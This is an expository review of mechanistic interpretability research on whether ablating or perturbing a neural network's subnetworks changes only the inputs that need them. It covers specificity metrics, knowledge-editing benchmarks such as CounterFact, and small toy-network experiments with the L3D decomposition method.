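# Specificity of subnetwork interventions: does changing one part of a neural network affect only the inputs that use it?

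## What does it mean for a subnetwork to serve particular inputs?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms trained neural networks run. Some researchers in the field think that a network's weights divide into *subnetworks*, each doing a small computation that only some inputs need. A language model might have one subnetwork for closing brackets and another that holds the fact that the sky is blue. If so, changing the bracket subnetwork should alter the model's predictions after an open bracket but not its predictions about the sky. *Specificity* is the degree to which an intervention affects only the inputs that need the subnetwork it changes.

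### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a function $f(x, W)$, where $x$ is an input such as an image or a piece of text, and $W$ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the outputs more accurate. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The lists computed between the input and the output are called hidden activations. The activations change from input to input but the weights stay the same, so it isn't obvious how a weight could matter to some inputs and not to others.

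A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture, though there is no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space, which is the feature's embedding. If two features with embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 e_1 + x_2 e_2$.

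A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Networks can use these directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their embeddings as a pentagon.

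Superposition causes features to interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, under which two features interfere whenever the inner product of their directions is not zero. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes that modifying one of two overlapping features disturbs the other.

### How a weight can go unused

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe two simple ways that some of a network's weights can do nothing on a particular input.

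One is that the weights read from a direction orthogonal to the activations. Take a neuron with two incoming weights, 1 and −1, and an input that produces the activations 2 and 2. The weighted sum is 2 − 2 = 0. Double both weights, or multiply them by a hundred, and the sum is still 0. On another input, with activations 2 and 1, the sum is 1, and doubling the weights doubles it. So the same change to the same weights has no effect on one input and a large effect on the other. (Notice that it has to be a change to both weights together. Changing the first weight alone would affect both inputs.)

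The other way a weight can go unused is through a ReLU neuron that outputs zero. Suppose the sum arriving at the neuron is −4. ReLU turns it into 0, so every outgoing weight multiplies 0 and its value has no effect. The incoming weights can also change somewhat without effect. A change that raises the sum by 3 leaves it at −1 and the neuron stays off, but a change that raises it by 5 turns the neuron on. Whether a weight counts as unused can therefore depend on how much it changes, which matters for almost every experiment on the subject.

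Unlike in these two examples, real networks have no sharp line between parts that an input doesn't use and parts that it hardly uses. With superposition, the activations for one feature usually have a small component along the embeddings of others, so the inner product is near zero but not exactly zero. The language model in the 2026 paper also uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a similar but smooth function that gives small negative values for many negative sums where ReLU would give zero.

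Networks can be expected to have much of this slack because many different settings of their weights compute the same function, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, two of the matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling the first and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. They identify three more sources of freedom: linear dependence among the activations within a layer, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. All of these concern the whole dataset. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) argue that a network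 with slack over all its training data probably has extra slack over any subset of it.

That step seems right. A smaller set of inputs imposes fewer constraints, so the freedom to change weights without changing outputs can only stay the same or grow. But it doesn't follow that the extra freedom divides neatly into separate parts, one for each computation. Chrisman and colleagues also worry that this freedom may be a product of current training methods, and that some future method could pack computations so tightly that little of it remains.

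### Three meanings of "subnetwork"

The most literal kind of subnetwork is a masked set of weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) take a trained network, freeze its weights, and pick one part of its task, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards good performance on addition and penalises keeping weights, so the mask tends to drop weights that addition doesn't need, and the remaining weights are the addition subnetwork.

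In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that masks of this sort favour computations that line up with individual weights, even though gradient descent (the usual training procedure) does not particularly favour such computations. They propose using directions in parameter space instead. If all the network's weights are written as one long list, a direction specifies how much to change each entry relative to the others. For example, a network might spread the fact that the sky is blue over many neurons in several layers, and they contend that a single direction would still capture it. The pair of weights 1 and −1 above is a small example, since the useful unit there was a joint change to both.

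Chrisman and colleagues also use directions, restricted to low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to another. Its output is the second direction, scaled by how much of the incoming activation lies along the first. A low-rank matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. The restriction greatly reduces computation. It also fits the idea of a small computation, because a subnetwork that handles few features shouldn't need to read from or write to many directions.

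Finally, a subnetwork can be a sum of rank-one pieces that are themselves parts of the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix $W$ into subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top,$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads from and $u_c$ the one it writes to. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. Pieces that the network tends to need on the same inputs then go together into a larger component, possibly across several matrices. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues did this to a language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and by their estimate the model needed 205 of them, on average, at any one position in a text.

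The choice among these definitions determines which interventions are possible. With a mask or a sum of pieces, one can remove a subnetwork by deleting its weights or subtracting its pieces. This is called ablation, and it can be partial, since one can also subtract half a piece. A direction has no natural size. Chrisman and colleagues scale theirs to unit length, and their method is as likely to return a direction $v$ as its opposite $-v$, so no particular amount of it corresponds to the whole subnetwork. They instead perturb the weights, moving them some distance $\delta$ along the direction, and run the network with the new weights, $f(x, W + \delta v)$.

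We can also define "needed" in terms of ablation. In their paper on stochastic decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues call a piece causally unimportant for an input if ablating it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, doesn't change the output. They give each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each input.

### The hypothesis

Chrisman and colleagues found their subnetworks by breaking up gradients of the difference between pairs of outputs. They hoped that if subnetworks are sparse computations, which only a small share of inputs need, perturbing the weights along one subnetwork would have "a strong effect on the predictions of relevant samples, and little effect on others". Braun and colleagues had set a stricter requirement a few months earlier. On inputs that use the fact about the sky, any movement along its direction should change the output, and on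 all other inputs, deleting that direction should change nothing.

Distinguishing a "strong" effect from a "little" one requires a measure of change. Language models output a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the usual way to measure change in these probabilities is KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ before the intervention and $q_i$ is its probability afterward, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is 0 if the predictions are identical, and about 0.51 if the probabilities of two words shift from 50% each to 90% and 10%.

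The sentence from 2025 contains two claims: that the intervention strongly changes predictions on relevant inputs, and that it barely changes them on the rest. These claims are independent, but it is easy to establish one and write as if both had been shown. Suppose someone ablates what they take to be the blue-sky subnetwork of a language model and measures the average KL divergence on prompts about the colour of the sky and on a sample of other prompts. The figures in this example are invented.

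| | Other prompts change little (0.01) | Other prompts change a lot (1.50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sky prompts change a lot (2.00)** | Both claims hold: the effect is specific | The fact is gone, and so is much else |
| **Sky prompts change little (0.02)** | Nothing much happens anywhere | The damage falls on the wrong inputs |

In the upper right cell, ablation strongly affects the relevant inputs, but other prompts also use the ablated weights. In the lower left, ablation affects neither the sky prompts nor the others, perhaps because the network stores the fact twice and the remaining copy is enough. Deleting the entire network would strongly affect sky prompts, and changing nothing would leave the others unaffected, but you would learn nothing about a blue-sky subnetwork from either result.

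Csordás and colleagues had already built this distinction into their tests with masks. To test whether a set of weights is *responsible* for a subtask, they kept only those weights and checked whether the network could still do the subtask. To test whether the subtask needs those weights and the rest of the task doesn't, they inverted the mask, which deleted those weights, and tested both parts. In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two, both modulo 100. When they deleted the weights for the first sum, a feedforward network's accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second fell only to 94%. The separation was sharper in an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps. Its accuracy after the deletion was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

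Those results belong in the upper left cell of the table, but the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, which pushes a network towards separate weights from the start. When the same researchers trained a network to add or multiply the same two numbers through shared inputs and outputs, the operations shared more weights in the input and output layers, and the researchers doubted that the separation would be enough to prevent interference.

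The hypothesis also doesn't apply to circuits that are relevant to every output. Chrisman and colleagues raise the possibility of such a circuit, which would support the more specialised ones. It would have no other inputs for an intervention to leave unaffected, so specificity can't test whether someone has identified it correctly.

### Why researchers want it to be true

Part of the appeal is that each part of a network could then be explained separately. Nobody can understand a whole network at once, and reverse engineering usually proceeds one piece at a time. This only works if the explanation of one piece remains true when the others are put back. Bushnaq and colleagues make this condition explicit in the 2026 paper. Suppose a set of pieces $S_1$ explains the output on input $x_1$, and another set $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$. The two explanations can be merged only if a network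 built from both sets gives approximately the right output on both inputs. That requires the pieces added for $x_2$ to have little effect on the output for $x_1$, which is the "little effect on others" half of the hypothesis.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate how explanations of which pieces of a network each text needs can be individually perfect but worthless. For every training text, one could invent a new set of weights that happens to produce the right output on that text, and call it the only piece the text needs. The resulting explanations would amount to a lookup table, which one could construct without ever looking inside the network. To exclude this trick, we can require that the outputs stay right when unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations that leave some of them in. The invented pieces fail this test because any that stay in spoil the outputs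 on texts they weren't made for. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how much of this robustness an explanation needs.

The other attraction is that, if one subnetwork holds one behaviour, editors can change that behaviour by arithmetic on the weights, without further training and with little risk to everything else the model does. Braun and colleagues expected precise editing, and the deliberate removal of knowledge, to become easier once a mechanism is described as a vector of weights, because an editor would modify the weights anyway. Chrisman and colleagues suggested identifying the subnetworks involved in an unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), freezing the existing weights, and letting further training move the model only along those subnetworks' directions in weight space. They proposed comparing this with other ways of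 intervening on a model, but did not run the experiment.

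## How is specificity measured?

To test specificity, researchers usually pick an intervention, such as ablating one subcomponent, and divide a set of inputs into relevant inputs and all others. They run every input through the network with the original weights and again with the changed weights. Then they measure how much each output changed and compare the two groups.

A language model makes a separate prediction at each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, so an input usually means one token together with everything before it.

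Let $D(x)$ be the change in output on input $x$, for instance a KL divergence. If $A$ is the set of relevant inputs and $B$ the set of others, the simplest measure of specificity is the ratio of the mean changes:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} D(x)}{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} D(x)}$$

In the invented blue-sky example, the specific ablation had $R = 2.00/0.01 = 200$, and the ablation that also damaged much else had $R = 2.00/1.50 \approx 1.3$. A ratio is hard to interpret without its two means, because changes of 0.02 and 0.0001 would also give $R = 200$, even though such an ablation would do almost nothing.

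The ratio also depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose a small perturbation moves a model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) ten times as far on relevant inputs as on others. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so the ratio is about 10 in logits and about 100 in KL divergence. Ratios from two papers are comparable only if both use the same $D$.

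### A result with no denominator

Measuring an ablation only on the relevant inputs can show that its effect is large, but not that it is specific. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues studied the prompt `< u , v >`, where their language model gave a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket after `v`. They picked the two subcomponents that contributed most directly to this prediction, one in each of the last two layers. Ablating one lowered the probability to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The joint drop amounts to a large KL divergence of at least 1.0, regardless of how the rest of the probability moved.

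These figures come from a single prompt, so there is no set $B$. The same ablation might leave predictions on other English text unchanged, or it might ruin the prediction of every full stop. Some of the lost probability went to other delimiters such as `)`, as if the ablation had removed information about which bracket was open but not that one was open. This hints at a narrow effect, but the evidence still comes from the same prompt.

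Another ablation on this prompt shows why the other inputs matter. Removing one subcomponent from the last layer's attention output also destroyed the bracket prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this happened because the subcomponent sets the typical size of the activations, which has nothing to do with brackets. Someone who looked only at the probability of `>` could easily have mistaken the subcomponent for part of a bracket-closing mechanism.

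### Output numbers and accuracy

Toy networks often output plain numbers, so changes in their output can be measured without KL divergence. Chrisman and colleagues built networks in which, for example, output 3 should equal the square of input 3. They perturbed the weights along one subnetwork at a time, varying the size $\delta$ of the perturbation, and recorded how much each output changed over 1,000 inputs. If a subnetwork computes the square of input 3, perturbing it should change output 3 and leave the other outputs unchanged.

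Grouping the changes by output index rather than by input can hide off-target effects. For example, if the perturbation raises output 3 on an input where feature 3 is absent, the change is off-target, but averaging over output 3 counts it as on-target. Chrisman and colleagues also plotted individual inputs, which makes this mistake less likely, but they didn't quantify the comparison and described the ratio of relevant to irrelevant change in the squaring network only as "very high".

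For tasks with right and wrong answers, one can compare accuracies instead. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke either the "inside" rule or the "contact" rule, so the researchers could sort the test questions by which rule a network needed. They learned a mask for the weights behind one rule, much as Csordás and colleagues had, and computed

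$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the target rule} - \text{accuracy on the other rule}.$$

The gap was measured twice, once with only the masked weights in place and once with those weights deleted. If the network implements the two rules in separate weights, the first gap should be positive and the second negative. If the same weights implement both rules, both gaps should be near zero.

The gap is easy to read, but it doesn't show the two accuracies used to calculate it. Suppose a network starts at 100% on both rules and has a gap of −40 points after the deletion. Its accuracy could be 60% on the target rule and 100% on the other, in which case only the target rule was affected. But it could also be 25% (chance, with four images) on the target rule and 65% on the other, which means the deletion also lowered accuracy on the other rule by 35 points. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of change,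 because a network's confidence can fall a long way before its answer changes. And since the comparison involves just one other rule, it doesn't measure damage to anything else the network can do.

### The specificity score in knowledge editing

Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to change single facts in a language model, had their own "specificity" score before any work on parameter decomposition. Later studies of the score mostly found that it was too lenient.

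*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that inserts a fact through a rank-one change to one weight matrix. Meng and colleagues first tested it on zsRE, a benchmark that pairs each edit with one unrelated fact and checks whether the model still gets that fact right. The unedited model was right 24.2% of the time, and models edited by seven different methods were right between 23.2% and 24.9% of the time. Because the scores barely differed, Meng and colleagues concluded that the test was not a sensitive measure of damage. An edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects, so a test that checks one of the many unrelated facts can easily miss the damage.

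CounterFact is a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, each with *neighbouring* prompts. If the edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the neighbouring prompts concern other things that are in Paris. The Neighborhood Score is the fraction of these prompts on which the correct answer, Paris, keeps a higher probability than the inserted one, Rome. This measure detected damage from ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement, which lowered the language model GPT-J's score from 83.0% to 10.3%.

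Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that even this test was too easy. After an edit placing the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could lead the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the inserted statement in front of every neighbouring prompt. This lowered ROME's score on GPT-J from 0.79 to 0.33. The misleading sentence itself caused some of that drop, since the unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63. But the gap between the edited and unedited models grew from 0.04 to 0.30, and the ranking of methods changed. Constrained fine-tuning had scored slightly below its best competitor on the old prompts but came out ahead on the new ones.

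The Neighborhood Score also compares the probabilities of only two words. If "Paris" falls from 60% to 12%, "Rome" rises from 1% to 10%, and the remaining probability goes to other words, the result still counts as a success because "Paris" is more likely than "Rome". The KL divergence, however, is at least 0.67. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

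However, their KL values look too small. For ROME on GPT-J with the harder prompts, the average is 0.000018. On the same prompts, the probability of the correct answer is on average 0.11 higher than that of the inserted one before the edit and 0.12 lower after it, which implies an average divergence of at least 0.026. The software may have averaged over the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case the real figure would be about 0.9. Whatever the explanation, these values shouldn't be compared with KL divergences from other papers.

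*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines the specificity of an edit as the similarity between the model's behaviour before and after it, without reference to correct answers. *HiEdit* (2026) still uses the standard CounterFact metrics, while *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and the overlap between the model's most likely tokens before and after the edit.

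### Averages, percentiles and rare damage

Two 2026 studies of subcomponents both measured change with KL divergence, but they summarised it over a large amount of text in different ways.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that their language model needs at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`. The edit was supposed to make the model continue with `o`, so they measured the on-target effect as the average probability of `o` at those characters. They measured off-target effects with two averages of KL divergence. The local average covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each character where the subcomponent is needed. The global average covers all tokens in the dataset where it is not needed. The local average tests the text where side effects seem most likely, but it includes only about 2,000 tokens, from 50 passages in the test set. The global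 average includes far more text, but most of it has nothing to do with emoticons, so the average can easily hide large changes on a few tokens.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, looked for the subcomponents a language model uses to complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They ablated each subcomponent and measured the KL divergence on the two prompts. To measure off-target effects, they took the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens of general text. They call this the "worst-case" divergence (their quotation marks), but with 100,000 tokens, the divergence on the worst 1,000 could increase arbitrarily without changing the 99th percentile.

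An invented example shows what each summary can miss. Take 100,000 tokens, of which 100 are relevant, and suppose an ablation changes the predictions on all 100 by a KL divergence of 2. Of the 99,900 other tokens, 99.5% change by 0.001, which is negligible, and 0.5% change by 1, which is serious. The mean change on the other tokens is

$$0.995 \times 0.001 + 0.005 \times 1 \approx 0.006,$$

so the ratio is $2/0.006$, or about 330.

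| Summary of the 99,900 other tokens | Value |
|---|---|
| Median KL divergence | 0.001 |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.006 |
| 99th percentile | 0.001 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 |
| Tokens that change by more than 0.1 | about 500 |

The ablation damaged about 500 unrelated tokens, five times as many as the relevant ones, so a visibly changed token picked at random would have a one in six chance of being relevant. Yet the ratio of 330 makes the result look excellent, and the 99th percentile makes it look even better. The mean is six times the median, which hints at the problem, but nobody would notice this from the ratio alone.

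How much this matters depends on the purpose. A ratio of 330 is enough to show that a subnetwork has *some* special connection to the relevant tokens. It probably isn't enough for someone who wants to delete the subnetwork from a model that people use, who would also want to know what the 500 tokens have in common. If they are all dates, for example, the ablation has damaged the model's handling of dates. Counting the tokens above a threshold and reading the worst of them would reveal this, as would a plot of the full distribution, which Vigouroux and Sharkey provide for some of their edits.

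### Who decides which inputs are relevant?

All of these measures take the division into relevant and other inputs as given, and a different division can produce a very different result.

In toy networks and artificial tasks, the design determines which inputs an intervention should affect. Chrisman and colleagues generated their toy inputs, so they knew which features were present in each. Lepori and colleagues knew which rule each odd image broke. These labels exist before anyone changes the weights, so the test can show that an intervention isn't specific. Ordinary text has no such labels, because nobody knows in advance which computations the model performs, let alone which tokens need them.

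Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate causal importance, and use its estimates to label the tokens of ordinary text. The training penalises high importance values as well as changes in the output, so the labels are biased towards "not needed", and a small real effect may be given an importance of 0. Also, if the training already required ablations to be harmless wherever importance is 0, finding that they are harmless there mostly confirms that the training worked. The emoticon edit is a more independent test, because it makes the subcomponent write something new instead of shrinking the subcomponent.

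Causal importance might not be the right label for an edit that changes what a subcomponent writes. Bushnaq and colleagues also measure a subcomponent's *activation*, which is how strongly the incoming activations line up with its read direction, scaled by the size of its write direction. They expect more tokens to have some activation than to have causal importance, because of superposition. They also point out that later parts of the network can suppress a strong activation before it affects the output. That suppression may not work after the edit, so tokens with high activation and low causal importance seem like a good place to look for side effects.

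The remaining option is to label the tokens with the largest measured effect as the relevant ones, but this makes the test of specificity circular. Suppose a random perturbation, unconnected to any computation, changes the model's predictions at 10 of 1,000 tokens by a KL divergence of 1, perhaps because the model's top predictions there were almost equally probable, and at the other 990 by 0.01. If those 10 tokens are labeled relevant, the ratio of the effect on relevant tokens to the effect on the rest is 100. Almost any intervention would pass this test, because uneven effects are so common.

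It is easy to slip into this. Vigouroux and Sharkey illustrate several subcomponents that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, by colouring each token according to the KL divergence when they ablate the subcomponent. They call the result an activation pattern. This is a reasonable way to find out what a subcomponent might do, but the pattern can't also serve as evidence that the ablation affects only the right tokens. Their comparison between CSS and other languages avoids most of the problem, because the language of a file is a label that doesn't depend on the ablation. (It doesn't avoid all of it, since they had shortlisted subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text.)

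Chrisman and colleagues likewise used an effect-based score to interpret subnetworks in a small language model trained on children's stories. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each subnetwork affected the predictions on 10,000 texts, then read the texts it affected most. For one subnetwork, the top five all ended in "Once upon". Reading the top texts can suggest a description of what a subnetwork affects, but it can't show that the description is wrong. To test specificity, one could write down the description "texts that end in 'Once upon'", collect new texts that do and don't fit it, perturb the subnetwork, and compare the effects on the two groups.

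### Effects on later tokens

Labels for individual tokens cause a further difficulty in language models, because an intervention can change the prediction at a token where the subnetwork is inactive.

This happens because attention at each token reads from the activations at earlier tokens. In the bracket prompt, suppose a subcomponent in an early layer is needed only at `<`, where it records that an angled bracket has opened. Its causal importance at `v`, three tokens later, is therefore 0. But ablating it at every token changes the activations at `<`. Attention at `v` then reads the changed activations, and the model becomes less likely to close the bracket.

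In this prompt, predicting `>` depends strongly on attention. Bushnaq and colleagues traced information about the open bracket from `<` to `v` through the attention in three of the model's four layers. When they ablated the relevant output subcomponents of the second layer's attention at `v`, the probability of `>` fell from 0.547 to 0.015.

For the purposes of the hypothesis, the change at `v` is not an off-target effect, because the prediction there depends on the bracket and was supposed to change. But sorting tokens by causal importance would put `v` among the other inputs, making the subnetwork look less specific than it is. Real damage can also reach `v` by the same route, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish it from the intended change.

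The average over 20 tokens on either side mixes these cases together. The language models in these studies attend only to earlier tokens, so a change at the emoticon can't affect the 20 tokens before it. Predictions at those tokens change only if the edit acts on them directly or a change carries over from even earlier tokens. Predictions at the 20 tokens after the emoticon can also change because those tokens attend to it. Separate averages for the two sides would give some idea of how much of the effect attention carries forward.

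When Vigouroux and Sharkey calculate the 99th percentile, they exclude every sequence that contains one of their target prompts verbatim. This keeps the intended change in the completions of "import numpy as" from counting as a side effect. But it also excludes the code right after the import statement, where one would expect to see any damage that attention carries forward.

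## Does the hypothesis hold in small networks whose computations are known?

Chrisman and colleagues built four small networks with known computations to test a method for finding subnetworks. In two of them, they also perturbed the subnetworks, and the relevant outputs changed far more than the other outputs, as the hypothesis predicts. Both networks were fairly easy cases, though.

### How the method finds subnetworks

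The method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight increases. If a small change to a weight doesn't affect the quantity on a particular input, that weight's entry for that input is 0.

L3D needs a quantity whose gradient shows which weights an input uses. Chrisman and colleagues use the divergence between the network's output on that input and a reference output, which is the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. Divergence from the network's original output wouldn't work because it is at its minimum, zero, before the weights change, so its gradient is zero too. They had also considered a reference with equal values everywhere, which wouldn't reflect the network's usual outputs, and the average output, which could lose the correlations between outputs.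 All three references seemed to work in early prototypes, though they didn't compare them rigorously.

Training then repeats these steps on batches of inputs:

1. For each input $x_i$, pick a random input $x_r$ and compute the gradient $g_i = \nabla_W D(f(x_i, W), y_r)$ at the network's original weights, where $y_r$ is the output on $x_r$ and is held fixed. $D$ is a normalised squared error for networks that output plain numbers, and KL divergence for networks that output probabilities.
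2. Multiply $g_i$ by a matrix $V^{in}$, which turns the list of one number per weight into a much shorter list of one number per subnetwork.
3. Pool these numbers over the whole batch, keep the 10% with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. One input may keep three subnetworks and another may keep none.
4. Multiply the result by a second matrix, $V^{out}$, to get a reconstructed gradient $\hat g_i$ with one number per weight again.
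5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert g - \hat g \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, and rescale each column of $V^{out}$ to unit length.

The columns of $V^{out}$ are the subnetworks. Suppose a network has three weights and two subnetworks, with directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and $V^{in}$ measures how much of the gradient lies along each. If an input has the gradient (2, 2, 0.1), these measurements are 2.83 and 0.1. Keeping only the first gives the reconstruction (2, 2, 0). The remainder has length 0.1 and the whole gradient has length 2.83, so the error is about 3.5%.

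L3D keeps the network's weights fixed during training and uses only gradients at those weights, which describe the effects of very small changes. Chrisman and colleagues later moved the weights a distance $\delta$ along a subnetwork's direction $v$ and computed $f(x, W + \delta v)$. The training had not already enforced that a large $\delta$ would affect only the inputs that use the subnetwork.

### Five features in two dimensions

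The first network is the five-feature kind that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. It compresses its inputs into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Chrisman and colleagues trained one and used L3D to decompose it into five rank-one subnetworks. Each subnetwork handled one feature and consisted of the weights that map that feature into the hidden layer and the weights that map it back out. The directions in which the subnetworks mapped features into the hidden layer were almost exactly parallel to the network's feature embeddings.

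The reconstruction error was 19%. The paper attributes it to interference on inputs with several features present, and predicts that it will be smaller in wider networks, which have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions.

They then generated 1,000 inputs and perturbed each subnetwork in turn. Perturbing subnetwork 1 mainly affected inputs where feature 1 was present. It also slightly affected some other inputs, because the embeddings of their features overlap with that of feature 1. They could switch a subnetwork's computation off entirely by moving far enough along its direction.

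A simplified version of this network shows how that can happen. Suppose the weights that write feature 1 and the weights that read it are equal lists of length 1, so that an input $x$ comes out as $x$. The subnetwork's direction covers both lists. Since the whole direction has length 1, moving a distance $\delta$ against it multiplies each list by $1 - \delta/\sqrt{2}$, and the output becomes

$$\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 x.$$

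This is zero at $\delta = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. But at $\delta \approx 2.83$ both lists have reversed their signs, the two reversals cancel, and the output is $x$ again. There is a right distance to move, and going further brings the computation back. (The trained network also has biases, constants that it adds in each layer, and a ReLU at the output, so it won't follow this formula exactly.)

The formula also shows that gradients can mislead even here. The output initially falls at a rate of $\sqrt{2}\,x$ per unit of distance. At that rate, it would fall by $2x$ by the time $\delta = 1.41$, twice the real change. The gradient is wrong at this distance because the two layers of weights multiply each other, so the output isn't linear in the weights. Chrisman and colleagues expected gradients to represent larger changes perfectly in networks like this one, at least until a ReLU switches on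 or off, because the networks are otherwise linear, but they are linear only in their inputs.

The choice of inputs also affects how specific the perturbations look. The reported sparsity of 0.05 presumably means that each feature is present in 5% of inputs. If so, about 50 of the 1,000 inputs contain feature 1, about 176 contain only other features, and about 774 are empty. A perturbation can change the output on an empty input only through the biases. Averaging over all 950 inputs without feature 1 would therefore make almost any perturbation look specific. The 176 inputs with other features are a better test, but Chrisman's group don't report separate figures for them.

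### Squaring five numbers

The second network was meant to be harder because its outputs are nonlinear functions of its inputs. It has five inputs between −1 and 1, four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons each, and five outputs, each of which should be the square of the corresponding input. L3D decomposed it into five rank-two subnetworks, and each one again corresponded to the path from a single input to its square.

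The reconstruction error was higher this time, at 32%. Chrisman and colleagues think this was mostly because they kept only the top 10% of values, which with five subnetworks allows an average of half a subnetwork per input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the five-feature network had the same average and a 19% error. The rank limit may also have raised the error. In a separate comparison, they tried 3, 5, 10 and 15 rank-one subnetworks, and the error fell as the number grew. With three, L3D still found subnetworks for single inputs, but only for three of the five inputs.

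Perturbing one subnetwork changed its own output a lot and the other outputs little. As $\delta$ increased, the other outputs eventually began to change too, but still much less than the perturbed subnetwork's output.

They also moved the weights along two subnetworks at once, trying different combinations of distances. Each relevant output mostly depended only on the distance moved along its own subnetwork. This is useful evidence because two subnetworks that each look specific when perturbed alone could still interfere when changed together. But it is a much milder test than removing many subnetworks at once.

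Switching off a computation was harder in this network. It has five weight matrices in sequence, with GELUs between them, and moving along a subnetwork's direction can change all five at once. The output therefore depends on products of up to five changes, and there may be no distance along that direction at which output 3 is zero for every value of input 3.

Chrisman and colleagues give the results for both networks only as plots and verbal descriptions, so a reader can't tell whether the ratio was 20 or 2,000, or how quickly it fell as $\delta$ grew. In describing the plot for the squaring test, they also write that the inputs came from the five-feature network's distribution, which has no negative values. This may be a mistake, but if it's correct, the test covered only half of the range on which the network was trained.

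### Why the distance matters

The off-target effects that appeared at larger $\delta$ are what one should expect from almost any smooth network. For a given input, the change in an output after moving a distance $\delta$ is approximately

$$\Delta(\delta) \approx s\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} c\,\delta^2,$$

where $s$ is the slope, the rate at which the output starts to change, and $c$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. L3D learns from slopes and has no information about curvature.

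In an invented example with two inputs, the relevant one has slope 1 and no curvature, and the other has slope 0.01 and curvature 0.2.

| Distance $\delta$ | Change on the relevant input | Change on the other input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 4.8 |

For very small distances, the ratio is close to 100, which is the ratio of the two slopes. The curvature contributes as much as the slope to the off-target change at $\delta = 0.1$, and twenty times as much as the slope at $\delta = 2$.

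Reducing the other input's slope from 0.01 to 0.001 would bring the ratio at tiny distances close to 1,000, but at $\delta = 2$ it would still be only 5.0. We can therefore infer very little about large perturbations from an excellent ratio for small ones, and the perturbations people care about can be large. Switching a computation off in the simplified five-feature network, for example, took a distance of 1.41.

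The approximation also assumes that the network is smooth. A large enough perturbation can turn on a ReLU neuron that was off on some input, and this can't be predicted from the gradient at the original weights because the neuron contributes no slope or curvature on that input while it is off.

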